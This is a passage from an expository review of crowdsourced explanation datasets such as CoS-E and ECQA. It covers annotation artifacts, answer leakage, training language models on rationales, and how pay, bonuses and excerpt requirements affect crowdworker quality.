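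More often, explanations of the same pair give different reasons. *LiTEx* sorts the explanations of 1,002 pairs into eight types. Six rely on the text, for example on word meanings or on something the premise doesn't mention, and two rely on world knowledge. In 61.2% of the pairs, the explanations included more than one type (78% of entailments, 57% of contradictions and 48% of neutral pairs).

Explanations for neutral pairs may vary less because often the only thing to point out is that the premise doesn't mention something. The highlighting rule may also have narrowed the choice by directing workers to whatever the hypothesis added. One annotator did all the sorting and split some long explanations into parts, which could have raised the count of types slightly. But that annotator and a second one agreed closely on a separate set of 201 explanations (kappa of 0.86).

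Highlights can hide differences between workers' explanations. For one sentence pair, two workers both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear them together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska.

*LiTEx* also had three language models, including GPT-4o, write several explanations for each pair. By a rough measure of similarity in meaning, their explanations covered at least one of the human ones for only 8–15% of pairs when the models first predicted which words people would highlight, 15–22% when they were given just the label, and 56–65% when they were given descriptions of the eight types. The 56–65% isn't surprising, because a prompt that describes eight kinds of reason will produce more varied explanations. The 8–15% suggests that predicted highlights gave the models little idea of people's reasons.

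All this variation makes automatic scoring unreliable. Camburu and colleagues compared the third human explanation for each example with the other two using BLEU, which counts the word sequences two texts share, and got 22.51. The network whose explanations were only 34.68% correct scored almost the same, 22.40. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that papers using e-SNLI for evaluation therefore compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand. With samples that small, a difference of ten percentage points between two models could easily be due to chance.

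## CommonsenseQA: two sets of explanations for the same questions

CommonsenseQA's multiple-choice questions about everyday situations have two sets of explanations. Workers wrote one set under loose rules for CoS-E (2019) and the other under much stricter rules for ECQA (2021). Different teams collected the sets, so the rules weren't the only difference, but comparing them with each other is still better than comparing either with e-SNLI.

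### The two procedures

Rajani, McCann and colleagues collected CoS-E on Mechanical Turk for *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019). Each worker saw a question, its options and the correct answer, with the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The worker highlighted relevant words in the question and then wrote a short explanation based on them. The browser blocked anyone who had highlighted nothing, written fewer than four words, or only copied part of the question or an option. Only one worker explained each question, so the researchers had no second explanation to compare it with. They deleted explanations that fit a template, such as "[answer] is the only option that is correct", and had them rewritten.

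For ECQA, workers had to give a reason for the correct option and a reason against each wrong one, and the dataset combines these into a single text. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (Yao, Sen and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 64 tokens for ECQA and 9 for CoS-E on the current version of CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. CoS-E's explanations for an earlier version with three options averaged 16 tokens.

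One question asks what the result of applying for a job is, and the options are anxiety and fear, increased workload, praise, less sleep and being employed. The CoS-E explanation is "being employed applying for job", which only joins the answer to words from the question. The ECQA explanation is that applying "is followed by attending interview which results in being employed", which at least adds a step. Its next sentence rejects all four wrong options without explaining why anxiety is wrong, which would be hard to do because applying for a job often causes anxiety.

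### What passed CoS-E's checks

Wiegreffe and Marasović found the explanation "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" 529 times among the 10,962 CoS-E explanations for the five-option questions. Variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear another 522 times, bringing the total to nearly a tenth of the dataset. The sentence about rivers has four words, the minimum the browser allowed, and Wiegreffe and Marasović think a single annotator was probably responsible for it. SNLI's requesters had noticed workers reusing sentences and forbidden it. Counting identical explanations would have exposed the problem in CoS-E.

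Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, found the rivers sentence under 119 of the 1,221 development questions (9.7%), and it was relevant to one of them. The sentence is less common in the training set, at about 4%. Researchers evaluate models on the development set because CoS-E has no explanations for the official test questions.

Another 134 explanations consist of "health complications". The checks required at least four words, so perhaps they didn't run on all of the data. Other explanations look like search results. For a question whose answer is "cooties", a worker submitted "american horror comedy film directed", which reads like part of an encyclopedia entry on the 2014 film *Cooties*. For a question about playing with toys, the explanation is "Diana play with New Toy Bus", apparently the title of a video. The rule against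 copying covered only the question and its options.

One of the researchers on *COPA-SSE* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2022) read 1,200 randomly chosen CoS-E explanations and judged only a small fraction acceptable. *COPA-SSE* therefore used a more restricted format for another set of commonsense questions. Workers wrote two phrases, such as "an apple" and "fruit", and picked the relation between them, such as "is a", from a list. They could chain several of these statements together. They earned $0.30 per explanation, and five other workers gave each explanation a rating out of five.

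The form didn't prevent nonsense. One worker explained why someone sang along to a favorite song on the radio with "This is a symbol of simple." But the ratings let the requesters find their best workers and invite them back at $0.40 per explanation. The share of explanations rated 3.5 or higher rose from 38% to 44%, and 98% of the questions had at least one explanation rated that high. The requesters selected workers and raised pay at the same time, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

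### Background knowledge and leakage

Sun and colleagues classified the explanations in CoS-E's development set by whether each one adds background knowledge that helps someone understand the answer and whether it leaks the answer. One researcher classified all 1,221. Three others checked 100 of them, and agreement was good on leakage (kappa of 0.84) and somewhat lower on background knowledge (0.65).

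| Type of explanation | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background, doesn't leak | Air can't stay in an object with a hole (why a punctured basketball isn't "full of air") | 4.83% |
| Adds background, leaks | Mexico is a large coffee producer (where to get great coffee: "mexico") | 6.72% |
| No background, leaks | "discount shop retail shop" (where to find a cheap book: "discount store") | 44.80% |
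| No background, doesn't leak | "This word is most relevant" (why someone would like a large house: "lots of space") | 43.65% |

By this count, 88.45% of the explanations add no background knowledge. The paper's abstract, introduction and tables each give different percentages.

When crowdworkers compared the two datasets directly on 120 questions, they found background knowledge in 30.0% of CoS-E's explanations and 85.8% of ECQA's. They also judged that ECQA's explanations leaked the answer more often (83.3% versus 43.3%). In another test, workers who saw an explanation and the answer options but not the question picked the right answer 43% of the time with CoS-E and 78% with ECQA.

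ECQA's explanations leak the answer more because its rules require annotators to argue against four of the five options, which reveals the fifth. Sun and colleagues point out that this doesn't make an explanation less useful to a person, who usually wants to know why an answer is right, not what it is. Leakage matters when the explanation is given to a model, because the model can copy the answer without using the reasons.

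The researchers also wrote deliberately empty explanations by turning each question into a statement with the answer filled in. For a question about where to find clothes that aren't pants, they wrote "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants." The CoS-E worker's explanation was nearly the same but less grammatical. Raters then chose which explanation, if either, they would give to a child or a foreigner who lacked the background knowledge. For CoS-E, they rejected both 92% of the time, chose the empty one 5% of the time, and chose the real one 3% of the time. For ECQA, they chose the real explanation 73% of the time and the empty one 9% of the time.

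### The correct option always comes first

The stricter procedure created its own annotation artifact. Every ECQA explanation discusses the correct option before the wrong ones, so a model can find the answer by checking which option the explanation discusses first.

Sun and colleagues measured the effect with T5, a language model that turns one text into another. They trained versions to answer the questions, attaching explanations to between 5% (about 490) and all of the training questions. Some versions were trained on explanations with the sentences in their original order, and others on explanations with the sentences shuffled. The table shows their accuracy on questions with five options, where random guessing would get 20%.

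| Explanations in training | Tested without explanations | Tested with explanations in original order | Tested with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.00% | 53.32% | 54.95% |
| 5%, original order | 55.45% | 93.94% | 76.66% |
| All, original order | 31.44% | 97.79% | 76.33% |
| 5%, shuffled | 54.05% | 86.65% | 86.35% |
| All, shuffled | 38.08% | 97.30% | 96.56% |

When trained on about 490 explanations in their original order, the model scored 93.94% on explanations in that order but 76.66% when their sentences were shuffled. Shuffling the sentences in the training explanations removed the gap. Sun and colleagues recommend this shuffling to anyone who trains on ECQA.

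A model trained with 5% of CoS-E's explanations scored 76.50% when given ECQA's explanations in their original order and 65.57% when they were shuffled. Many CoS-E explanations name the correct answer, so the model may similarly have learned to choose the first option it saw in the text.

Sentence order explains only part of the drop to 31.44%. A model trained on all the explanations in shuffled order also scored only 38.08% when tested without them. Both models were trained with an explanation beside every question, so neither was trained to answer from the question alone. Models trained with explanations for only 5% of the questions lost no more than three points when tested without any.

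Shuffling also does not remove the leakage. A sentence that rules out a motel, a hotel, a chair and a hospital reveals the remaining option wherever it appears in the text. The 96.56% result therefore shows that the model can read an ECQA explanation, which is easier than using the knowledge in it.

### Do the explanations help?

Rajani and colleagues first reported gains on the three-option questions. BERT alone answered 63.8% of the development questions correctly, and 65.5% when trained with CoS-E's explanations but tested without them. They then trained an early version of GPT to write explanations from the question and options, without the answer. With these explanations in both training and testing, BERT reached 72.6%. It scored 64.7% on the official test questions, about ten points above the best earlier model.

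The larger gain disappeared on the five-option questions, where BERT scored 56.7% without explanations, 58.2% after training with human explanations and 55.7% with model-written ones. Rajani and colleagues noticed that the model-written explanation often contained the correct answer but BERT didn't use it. The human explanations for this version were also shorter, and possibly worse, so the extra options may not be the only reason the gain disappeared.

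BERT answered 89.8% of the three-option questions correctly when it had the human explanations at test time, and 84.5% when the explanation replaced the question. People who tried to guess the answer from the explanation alone were right only about 52% of the time. BERT had trained on thousands of such explanations and may have learned patterns of phrasing that a reader wouldn't notice, though the people guessing may also have been careless.

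To test whether explanations can help without leaking the answer, Sun and colleagues looked at questions whose CoS-E explanations only add background knowledge. Training with 5% of CoS-E's explanations raised accuracy on these questions from 40.68% to 59.89%, which the abstract reports as a 47.22% improvement. There are only 59 such questions, so the gain is about 11 more correct answers.

The baseline is also low because the comparison model had never trained with explanations but had to read them in the test, which cut its accuracy on all the development questions from 57.00% to 46.11%. Some of the improvement must come from the model getting used to the format. On explanations that neither leak nor add anything, such as "This word is most relevant", the same training raised accuracy by almost nine points, from 45.97% to 54.72%. Background knowledge might account for the other ten points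 or so of the gain, but 59 questions may be too few to tell.

QuaRTz, a set of two-option questions about physical and other relationships, offers a cleaner test. Each question comes with a general statement that doesn't give away the answer, for example that a given volume of a denser substance is heavier. T5 scored 70.88% without the statements. With statements in both training and testing, it reached 81.51% when every training question had one, but only 67.86% when 5% of them did, which is lower than with no statements at all. Background knowledge can help a model, but the gain required far more explanations than the 5% in the paper's headline result.

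### Scoring a whole dataset by its usefulness

Yao and colleagues propose judging human explanations by how much they improve a model's accuracy, instead of treating them as a gold standard. Their score, TREU, adds two comparisons:

- TREU = (A<sub>both</sub> − A<sub>none</sub>) + (A<sub>test</sub> − A<sub>none</sub>)

Here A<sub>none</sub> is accuracy without explanations, A<sub>both</sub> is accuracy with explanations in training and testing, and A<sub>test</sub> is accuracy with explanations only in testing. For ECQA, T5's accuracies were 0.572, 0.989 and 0.746, so the score is 0.417 + 0.174 = 0.591. CoS-E scored 0.197 on the five-option questions and 0.133 on the three-option ones. Five datasets ranked in the same order by this score with T5 and with BART, another language model. Yao and colleagues conclude that even CoS-E's explanations, which people had judged noisy, are useful to models.

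Leakage weakens that conclusion because it also raises this score. Nearly half of the explanations in CoS-E's development set leak the answer without adding any background, and leakage may account for much of ECQA's 0.989 too.

The score also depends on details unrelated to the explanations. ECQA's explanations raised the accuracy of a T5 model that had never trained on them by 17 points in Yao and colleagues' study, but lowered the accuracy of a T5 model of the same size by almost four points in Sun and colleagues' study. The two teams split the questions and formatted the input differently, for instance by putting "because" or "explanation:" before the text. e-SNLI gets a negative score (−0.157) because its explanations sharply lowered the accuracy of a model that hadn't trained with them, even though using them in both training and testing raised accuracy from 90.7% to 98.1%.

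In ordinary use, a model isn't given a human explanation of the correct answer, so it has to write its own. Yao and colleagues also tested this by training T5 to produce an explanation along with its answer. Accuracy fell from 69.5% to 64.6% on the three-option CoS-E questions and from 57.2% to 51.3% on the ECQA questions. Sun and colleagues had one T5 model write explanations for another to read. The second model scored about 44% whether the first had learned from CoS-E or ECQA, compared with 57.00% for a model that used no explanations.

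### Explanations that raters prefer

A stronger model can write explanations that people like better than CoS-E's. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 between 8 and 24 examples of explained answers, then asked it to explain the correct answer to a new question. Raters on Mechanical Turk, who had passed a qualifying exam and earned $15 an hour, compared GPT-3's explanations with the human ones on 250 questions.

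| Examples shown to GPT-3 | Compared with | Preferred human | Tie | Preferred GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From CoS-E | CoS-E | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| By the researchers | CoS-E | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| From ECQA | ECQA | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| By the researchers | ECQA | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |

The researchers wrote only 115 explanations as examples for GPT-3, and these improved its results against both datasets. When given CoS-E's explanations as examples, GPT-3 sometimes reproduced "rivers flow trough valleys". Requesters who want a model to write explanations may therefore get more from a hundred careful examples than from thousands of hurried ones.

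The raters' preferences don't mean that GPT-3 gave better reasons. For the question about applying for a job, it wrote that this "can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome". All three raters preferred this to CoS-E's explanation, and two preferred it to ECQA's, although only ECQA's mentions the interview. In separate ratings, GPT-3's explanations contained much less new information than ECQA's but were more often judged acceptable overall. Acceptability correlated most with grammar (0.31) and hardly at all with new information (0.05). Some raters may also have marked ECQA down for its length, since Wiegreffe and colleagues didn't ask them to consider whether an explanation ruled out the wrong options.

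GPT-3 was also unreliable. All three raters accepted its explanation for only 46.3% of the CommonsenseQA questions, but when it wrote five explanations per question, at least one satisfied all three raters for 79.5%. The researchers therefore suggest paying people to judge explanations instead of writing them, because judging is quicker and requesters can compare several judgments of the same text.

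### Training newer models on rationales

By 2025, developers commonly trained smaller language models on rationales written by larger ones. Two studies from that year found that this often makes the smaller models less accurate. Neither study used human explanations. Their models are also old and small by late-2026 standards, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 18 tasks and kept only those that led to the correct answer. They trained Llama 2 either to give the answer alone or to write a rationale first. Training with rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of mathematics problems but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. Accuracy fell by about nine points on a task that tested whether two questions mean the same thing. Tasks that were harder for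 the model tended to benefit more.

Poor rationales don't seem to be the explanation. GPT-4o judged all but one of a sample of 360 to be helpful, and a person judged that one helpful too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales in three tasks with meaningless tokens of about the same length, accuracy returned to roughly the level of answer-only training. The extra length was evidently harmless, so the content of the rationales the models wrote must have caused the mistakes. In 100 questions that only the answer-only models got right, 57% of the errors came from faulty logic, 18% from reasoning about something irrelevant, and 23% from rationales that mostly repeated the question, as many of CoS-E's do.

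Another cause may be the way training weighs the words. A model normally learns from the average error over all the tokens it should have produced. If the answer is one token and the rationale is 99, the answer counts for 1% of the total, and the model spends most of its training learning to write the rationale. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, tested a method that averages the two separately and then adds them:

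- loss = average error per answer token + average error per rationale token

They compared it with other ways of using rationales on Chinese language tasks. A language model wrote the rationales from the correct answers. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, averaged 73.4% over five tasks when trained on answers alone. Putting the rationale before the answer lowered this to 61.3%, and putting it after the answer gave 68.1%. With the separate averages, accuracy was 77.0%. On the task most like CommonsenseQA, reading comprehension that requires common sense, accuracy was 56.6% with answers alone, 41.3% with the rationale first and 62.8% with separate averages.

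The method lets a model learn from rationales without having to write one before it answers. Shi and colleagues also found that adding rationales to the training data made models more accurate on types of tasks they hadn't trained on, rivaling models ten times their size.

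## Relevance judgments and pay experiments: what effort costs and what pay buys

The browser checks on e-SNLI and CoS-E could not stop workers from writing quick explanations that met the rules. A requester can make faking a reason take about as long as giving a real one, which researchers have tried with judgments of web pages. A requester can also pay more for good work, which researchers have tested mainly on jobs such as proofreading, where mistakes are easy to count.

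### Backing up a label with a quotation

Developers of search engines need people to judge whether a web page is relevant to a search. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers judge 700 pages on a four-point scale from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". Some workers only chose a label, while others also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. In a third, two-stage version, other workers reviewed the label and the excerpt. The researchers collected five judgments per page for each version, or 10,500 in all.

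Workers earned $0.05 per judgment, and anyone could take part, regardless of approval rate or location. The researchers reduced the labels to "relevant" or "not relevant" and compared them with those of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The table gives each design's accuracy as reported by Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, a longer analysis of the same data. When several workers judged a page, the majority vote determined its label.

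| Design | Pay per page | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One label | $0.05 | 65% |
| One label with an excerpt | $0.05 | 80% |
| One label with an excerpt, one reviewer | $0.10 | 85% |
| Five labels | $0.25 | 84% |
| Five labels with excerpts | $0.25 | 92% |
| Five labels with excerpts, dropping those whose excerpts match no other | $0.25 | 96% |
| One label with an excerpt, four reviewers | $0.25 | 96% |

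Requiring an excerpt raised a single worker's accuracy by 15 points, even though the researchers ignored the excerpts when calculating accuracy. One label with an excerpt cost five cents and was nearly as accurate as five plain labels combined.

The excerpts also seemed to add little time. Experienced workers, those who completed at least 20 tasks, averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without, which works out at a little over $6 an hour. In *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments*, a short version of the first paper, McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues describe this two-second difference as "no increase".

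But workers reached these speeds only with practice, and they sped up more slowly when they had to find an excerpt. Only 8% of workers reached 20 tasks, though they supplied about half of the judgments. If a requester gets a few items each from many people, excerpts will probably take noticeably longer.

Anyone who judges a page honestly has to look for evidence in it, so copying a passage adds little work. But in Sullivan and colleagues' movie-review study, labeling and highlighting a review took about 2.5 times as long as only labeling it, probably in part because people marked several passages per review instead of copying one.

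### Why an excerpt is hard to fake

A worker who is paid per item and only has to choose a label can click at random in a second or two. To support a random label with an excerpt, the worker has to open the page and find sentences that seem to fit. McDonnell and colleagues suspected that this takes at least as much effort as doing the task properly and so removes the reason to cheat. Workers may also expect the requester to catch them, since software can check whether an excerpt comes from the page.

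The researchers tested this only indirectly, by looking at accuracy. Accuracy could also have improved because different people did the work. Both tasks paid the same, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have expected the excerpt task to take longer and avoided it, abandoned it or rushed. If the people who left mostly wanted quick money, accuracy would rise even if nobody became more careful.

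In the 43% of the data that wasn't later lost, requiring excerpts raised accuracy from 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones, so a difference in experience, at least, doesn't explain the result.

An excerpt can show that a page is relevant but not that it is irrelevant, because the relevant part may be somewhere else. Workers who had to justify "not relevant" often quoted whatever the page was mainly about. When the search was for a Minnesota Public Radio program, one worker quoted an advertisement for Adobe Flash Player. Others entered "N/A". The requesters had provided a fixed sentence for pages that were mostly images, saying that the text did not help with the decision. Workers used it in about 10% of cases, including for ordinary irrelevant pages.

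The requesters considered dropping the excerpt for irrelevant pages, but this would have given workers a reason to choose "not relevant" because it was quicker. The same problem arises whenever workers choose the label and one label takes longer to justify than another. In e-SNLI, an entailment could require several reasons where a contradiction required one, but workers couldn't choose the label.

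Reasons in a worker's own words seem to deter carelessness less than excerpts do. A worker can make up a reason without opening the page, but has to open it to copy an excerpt. Kutlu and colleagues cite an image-labeling study in which asking for written justifications did not by itself improve accuracy. In another study they cite, justifying and then reconsidering an answer did improve accuracy, but spending the same money on more labels improved it more. In a third, workers who had to leave a comment often submitted unhelpful text that was hard to filter out automatically.

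### Using excerpts to check the labels

A requester can use workers' excerpts to decide which labels to trust. McDonnell and colleagues expected that workers in a hurry would copy the first suitable passage they found, and that workers who had read the page properly would therefore often copy the same one. For each page, they scored the similarity of every pair of excerpts by the characters they shared, and set a cutoff by rounding the highest score down to the nearest tenth. If the two most similar excerpts scored 0.87, for example, the cutoff was 0.8. They kept a label only if the similarity between its excerpt and another worker's was at least the cutoff.

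This filter raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%. But Kutlu and colleagues report that the same kind of filter lowered accuracy in a 2018 follow-up study. Careless workers who all copy the opening paragraph would also match one another, so the filter may depend on most workers being careful. It also discards workers who found different but equally good evidence.

In the two-stage design, a reviewer saw the label and excerpt from a worker called "Tom", agreed or chose another label, and explained why. In one search for dogs to adopt, Tom had marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" but quoted a passage saying that the dogs listed "all require a new home", and the reviewer changed the label to "Definitely Relevant". With only the label, the reviewer would have had to redo the whole task to check Tom's judgment.

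Both papers report that reviewers fixed 82% of Tom's errors without introducing any. This probably describes the combined verdict of four reviewers, because 78% of pages were right from the start and 18% were corrected, which adds up to the 96% accuracy in the table for four reviewers. With one reviewer, accuracy was 85%, though part of the gap may come from the tie-breaking rule, which counted a page as irrelevant whenever Tom and the reviewer disagreed.

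Reviewers also agreed with one another more than other workers did (a kappa of 0.85, compared with 0.79 for workers who supplied their own excerpts and 0.61 for those who gave only labels). Some of that agreement must come from having seen the same answer first, so their higher accuracy is better evidence that review works. Reviewing took experienced workers 26 seconds, about as long as judging a page from scratch.

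### What a template earns

Workers who write their own explanations are tempted to use templates because templates can earn them more per hour. In a hypothetical task that pays $0.10 per explanation, a careful worker who spends 60 seconds on each writes 60 an hour and earns $6. Another worker fills in a template in 15 seconds and submits 240 an hour. If the requester rejects 20% of these, that worker still earns $19.20 for the remaining 192.

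- hourly earnings = (3,600 / seconds per item) × pay per item × share accepted

The template earns more than careful work until the requester rejects 75% of the template answers, at which point both earn $6 an hour. That threshold depends only on how much faster the template is, not on the pay, since doubling the price doubles what both workers earn. If a careful answer takes 29 seconds and a fake one takes 20, as might happen when workers have to find an excerpt, the threshold falls to 31%.

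The example leaves out that rejections lower a worker's approval rate. Someone with a fifth of their submissions rejected would have a rate of 80% if they did no other work, and many requesters require 95%. Fear of a low rate probably deters some workers, but it also gives workers a reason to find the least effort a requester will accept, which may still be a template.

Rejecting enough bad explanations is expensive because somebody has to read the submissions. Even a requester who recognises every template immediately has to read 75% of the submissions to reject 75% of the templates. If a reviewer earning $6 an hour takes 20 seconds per explanation, each check costs 3.3 cents, a third of what the explanation cost.

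A bonus for approved work could close the gap instead. In the example, even if workers never received the bonus for template explanations, a careful worker would need an extra $0.22 per explanation to match $19.20 an hour, which would more than triple the price of each one.

### When more money improves the work

Experiments on higher pay have had mixed results. Mason and Watts (2009) varied pay in two experiments on Mechanical Turk. As Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) note in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, better-paid workers completed more tasks but did not perform better on each one. Mason and Watts suggested that workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, and so felt no more motivated than the others. The payment scheme mattered more than the pay level. A quota, which paid workers only if they finished a set amount of work, produced better work for less money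 than an equivalent piece rate.

Ho and colleagues did get better work by paying more. They offered 1,000 workers $0.50 each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, to which they had added 20 spelling mistakes. After accepting the task, some workers learned that they would also get $1 whatever they did, and others that they would get $1 if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers with no bonus. The conditional bonus cost less because only about half of the workers offered it earned it. Their average pay was $0.97, compared with $1.50 for those who got the bonus automatically.

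The researchers also guaranteed some workers payment if they found at least one mistake, which everyone could do within the first three lines. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Ordinary workers evidently try harder because they fear rejection, even when nobody has told them what the requester will accept. Ho and colleagues think this explains why higher pay helped in their experiment and not in earlier ones. Their workers didn't know how much was enough, so they did more when higher pay gave them more to lose. In the earlier studies, the tasks were easy or the instructions already gave workers an idea of what to do.

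The size of the bonus mattered more than the target, as long as the target seemed achievable. An offer of $0.05 had little or no effect, while each additional dollar was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found. Targets of 25% and 75% gave similar improvements, though the result for 25% was just short of statistical significance. A target of 100% gave no clear improvement.

A vague target can also work better than an exact one. Workers who had to find 25% of the mistakes that others found, a target of at most five, found 1.9 more mistakes than workers who were told to find five. The workers with the percentage target didn't know how many mistakes there were and may have aimed high to be safe.

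In another experiment, 800 workers were invited to say whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical. Those offered $0.50 plus $1 for getting 80% right did better than those paid a flat $1.50, who did better than those paid $0.50.

Bonuses failed to improve accuracy on two other tasks. Workers transcribing handwriting were already 95.2% accurate without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. Workers transcribing speech with heavy accents were only 75.4% accurate, but bonuses with three different targets made no significant difference, presumably because the workers couldn't make out the words however hard they tried.

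Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses work when extra effort produces better results. They suggest running a small pilot at a fixed price and checking whether people who take longer do better. In proofreading, workers found 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent, while in the two transcription tasks time and accuracy were not significantly related. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation across only four tasks. The pilot may also not be a practical test for explanations. Recorded times can include breaks, and in Malaviya and colleagues' study they poorly predicted which questions models could exploit.

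### Why explanations are harder to pay for

These experiments paid for typos, image comparisons and transcripts. To see what changes when the product is an explanation, it helps to use the model that Ho and colleagues propose. A worker picks the level of quality, q, that gives the highest value of:

- p × P(base pay | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay, b is the bonus and c(q) is the cost to the worker of producing work of quality q. The probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about how likely each payment is. Money improves quality only if the worker believes that better work is more likely to earn it. In proofreading, finding more mistakes clearly makes the bonus more likely. If a requester accepts any explanation that passes a form check, both probabilities stop rising once the worker has passed it. The worker's best choice is then the passing explanation with the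 lowest c(q), whatever the values of p and b.

To pay for quality beyond that point, a requester needs a way to measure it, and the measure may reward the wrong thing. A bonus for length would encourage padding. A bonus for high ratings might encourage fluent writing, since the raters who compared GPT-3's explanations with human ones favoured good grammar and gave almost no weight to new information. A bonus based on expert judgments might still improve explanations, but the requester would have to pay the experts too.

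Existing evidence from rationale collections doesn't settle whether pay helps. The pilot for the web-page study paid $0.10 for a judgment with an excerpt and $0.05 for one without, but only because the researchers expected excerpts to take longer. For *COPA-SSE*, the requesters raised pay and selected better workers at the same time.

### Incentives in studies of AI explanations

Pay also affects studies in which people use explanations instead of writing them. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to late 2023, in which crowdworkers made decisions with help from AI. Researchers mostly set pay by rule of thumb. Although 52 papers mention a bonus, only 12 discuss how incentives might have affected the results, and eight don't mention incentives. One study found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on the AI, while another found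 that the amount at stake did not affect trust in it.

Kaur and colleagues advise researchers to decide what behaviour they want before choosing the base pay and any bonus, and to report their reasons. They also note that what researchers do can differ from what they tell participants. In one study, researchers told participants that at least the top half would get $2 for thorough work, but paid it to everyone.

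In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), participants judged whether an AI model's answer to a question about an image was right. They saw the answer and the model's explanation, but not the image. They earned $2 for ten questions, plus a bonus that rose by $0.10 for each correct judgment and fell by $0.10 for each wrong one. Choosing "unsure" left the bonus unchanged, and the total bonus could not fall below zero.

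Under this scheme, answering raises a participant's expected pay whenever they are more than 50% confident, and the floor at zero makes guessing even less risky. Participants who saw only the explanation chose "unsure" about 9% of the time on one of the two datasets. That figure shows how often they preferred not to answer under these pay rules, which isn't quite the same as how often they felt unsure. If a wrong judgment had cost $0.30, answering would have raised expected pay only above 75% confidence, and participants would probably have chosen "unsure" more often.

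He and colleagues also made participants wait before answering, for the time an average adult needs to read the explanation plus ten seconds, or about 25 seconds for a 60-word explanation. A forced wait reduces the reward for rushing. If the template writer in the earlier example had to spend 60 seconds on each item, they would earn $4.80 an hour instead of $19.20. But workers can still skip the explanation, or do another task in a second window while the timer runs. The study didn't compare participants with and without the timer or the bonuses, so it doesn't show how much either one helped.

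### Paying for answers that predict other people's

*Peer prediction* is a way to pay for quality when the requester has no answer key. It rewards a worker for information that helps predict what other people report about the same item. For written explanations, a language model can estimate how likely a second worker's explanation is, before and after reading the first worker's:

- payment = log P(second explanation | item, label, first explanation) − log P(second explanation | item, label)

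Suppose the second worker wrote, about the race dog sentence pair, that race tracks are not usually in yards. If the model gives that sentence ten times the probability after reading the first worker's explanation, the payment is log 10, or 1 with base-10 logarithms. An all-purpose sentence such as "This word is most relevant" should leave the probability nearly unchanged and earn almost nothing. Copying the premise or giving away the label should also earn almost nothing, because the model already has both.

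The method assumes that the second worker is honest, that honest explanations of the same item have something in common, and that the model's probabilities are reasonable. If workers agreed in advance to submit "rivers flow through valleys", their explanations would predict one another very well, and they would be paid unless the requester noticed. A valid but unusual reason, such as the e-SNLI worker's remark that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska, would earn little. Peer prediction also needs at least two explanations per item, but CoS-E has only one.

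Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 incentive schemes for Mechanical Turk workers answering ordinary questions. One was the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people to predict how others will answer and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), which excerpts the researchers' summary, reports an average of 2.08 correct answers for workers with no special incentive. The Truth Serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers each added almost half a correct answer. Purely social incentives had no measurable effect.

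Ho and colleagues consider the performance payments in this experiment, only $0.03 on top of $0.30, too small to have much effect, so the success of the disagreement penalty is surprising. Being compared with other people may have made workers more careful regardless of the money, but the experiment tested so many schemes that one or two might have come out ahead by chance. The questions also had correct answers. When several answers are reasonable, as with many of the sentence pairs that Jiang and colleagues studied, a penalty for disagreement gives workers a reason to hide what they think and guess the majority's answer.

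## Workers who let a language model write their answers

Since late 2022, workers who don't want to write an explanation have been able to get one from ChatGPT in seconds. Some workers avoided writing explanations before then, as the encyclopedia fragment about *Cooties* in CoS-E suggests, but the results were often easy to spot. A language model's explanation is usually grammatical and on topic. If the worker pastes in the task's rules along with the item, the explanation can also meet a minimum length and include the required words.

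Workers have to read an item to label it, so writing is probably the slowest part of explaining it. Workers paid per item can therefore earn more per hour by having a language model write the explanation, just as they can by using a template. Requesters can't find the model's explanations by searching for a stock phrase, as they can with templates, because the wording varies from item to item. A requester who suspects that a model wrote an explanation can rarely prove it, because a careful person might have written the same sentence.

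### Detecting model use in 46 summaries

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how common this was on Mechanical Turk. They paid 44 workers $1 per summary to condense medical journal abstracts to about 100 words, and expected each summary to take four minutes. The task came from a 2019 study, so they already had summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed.

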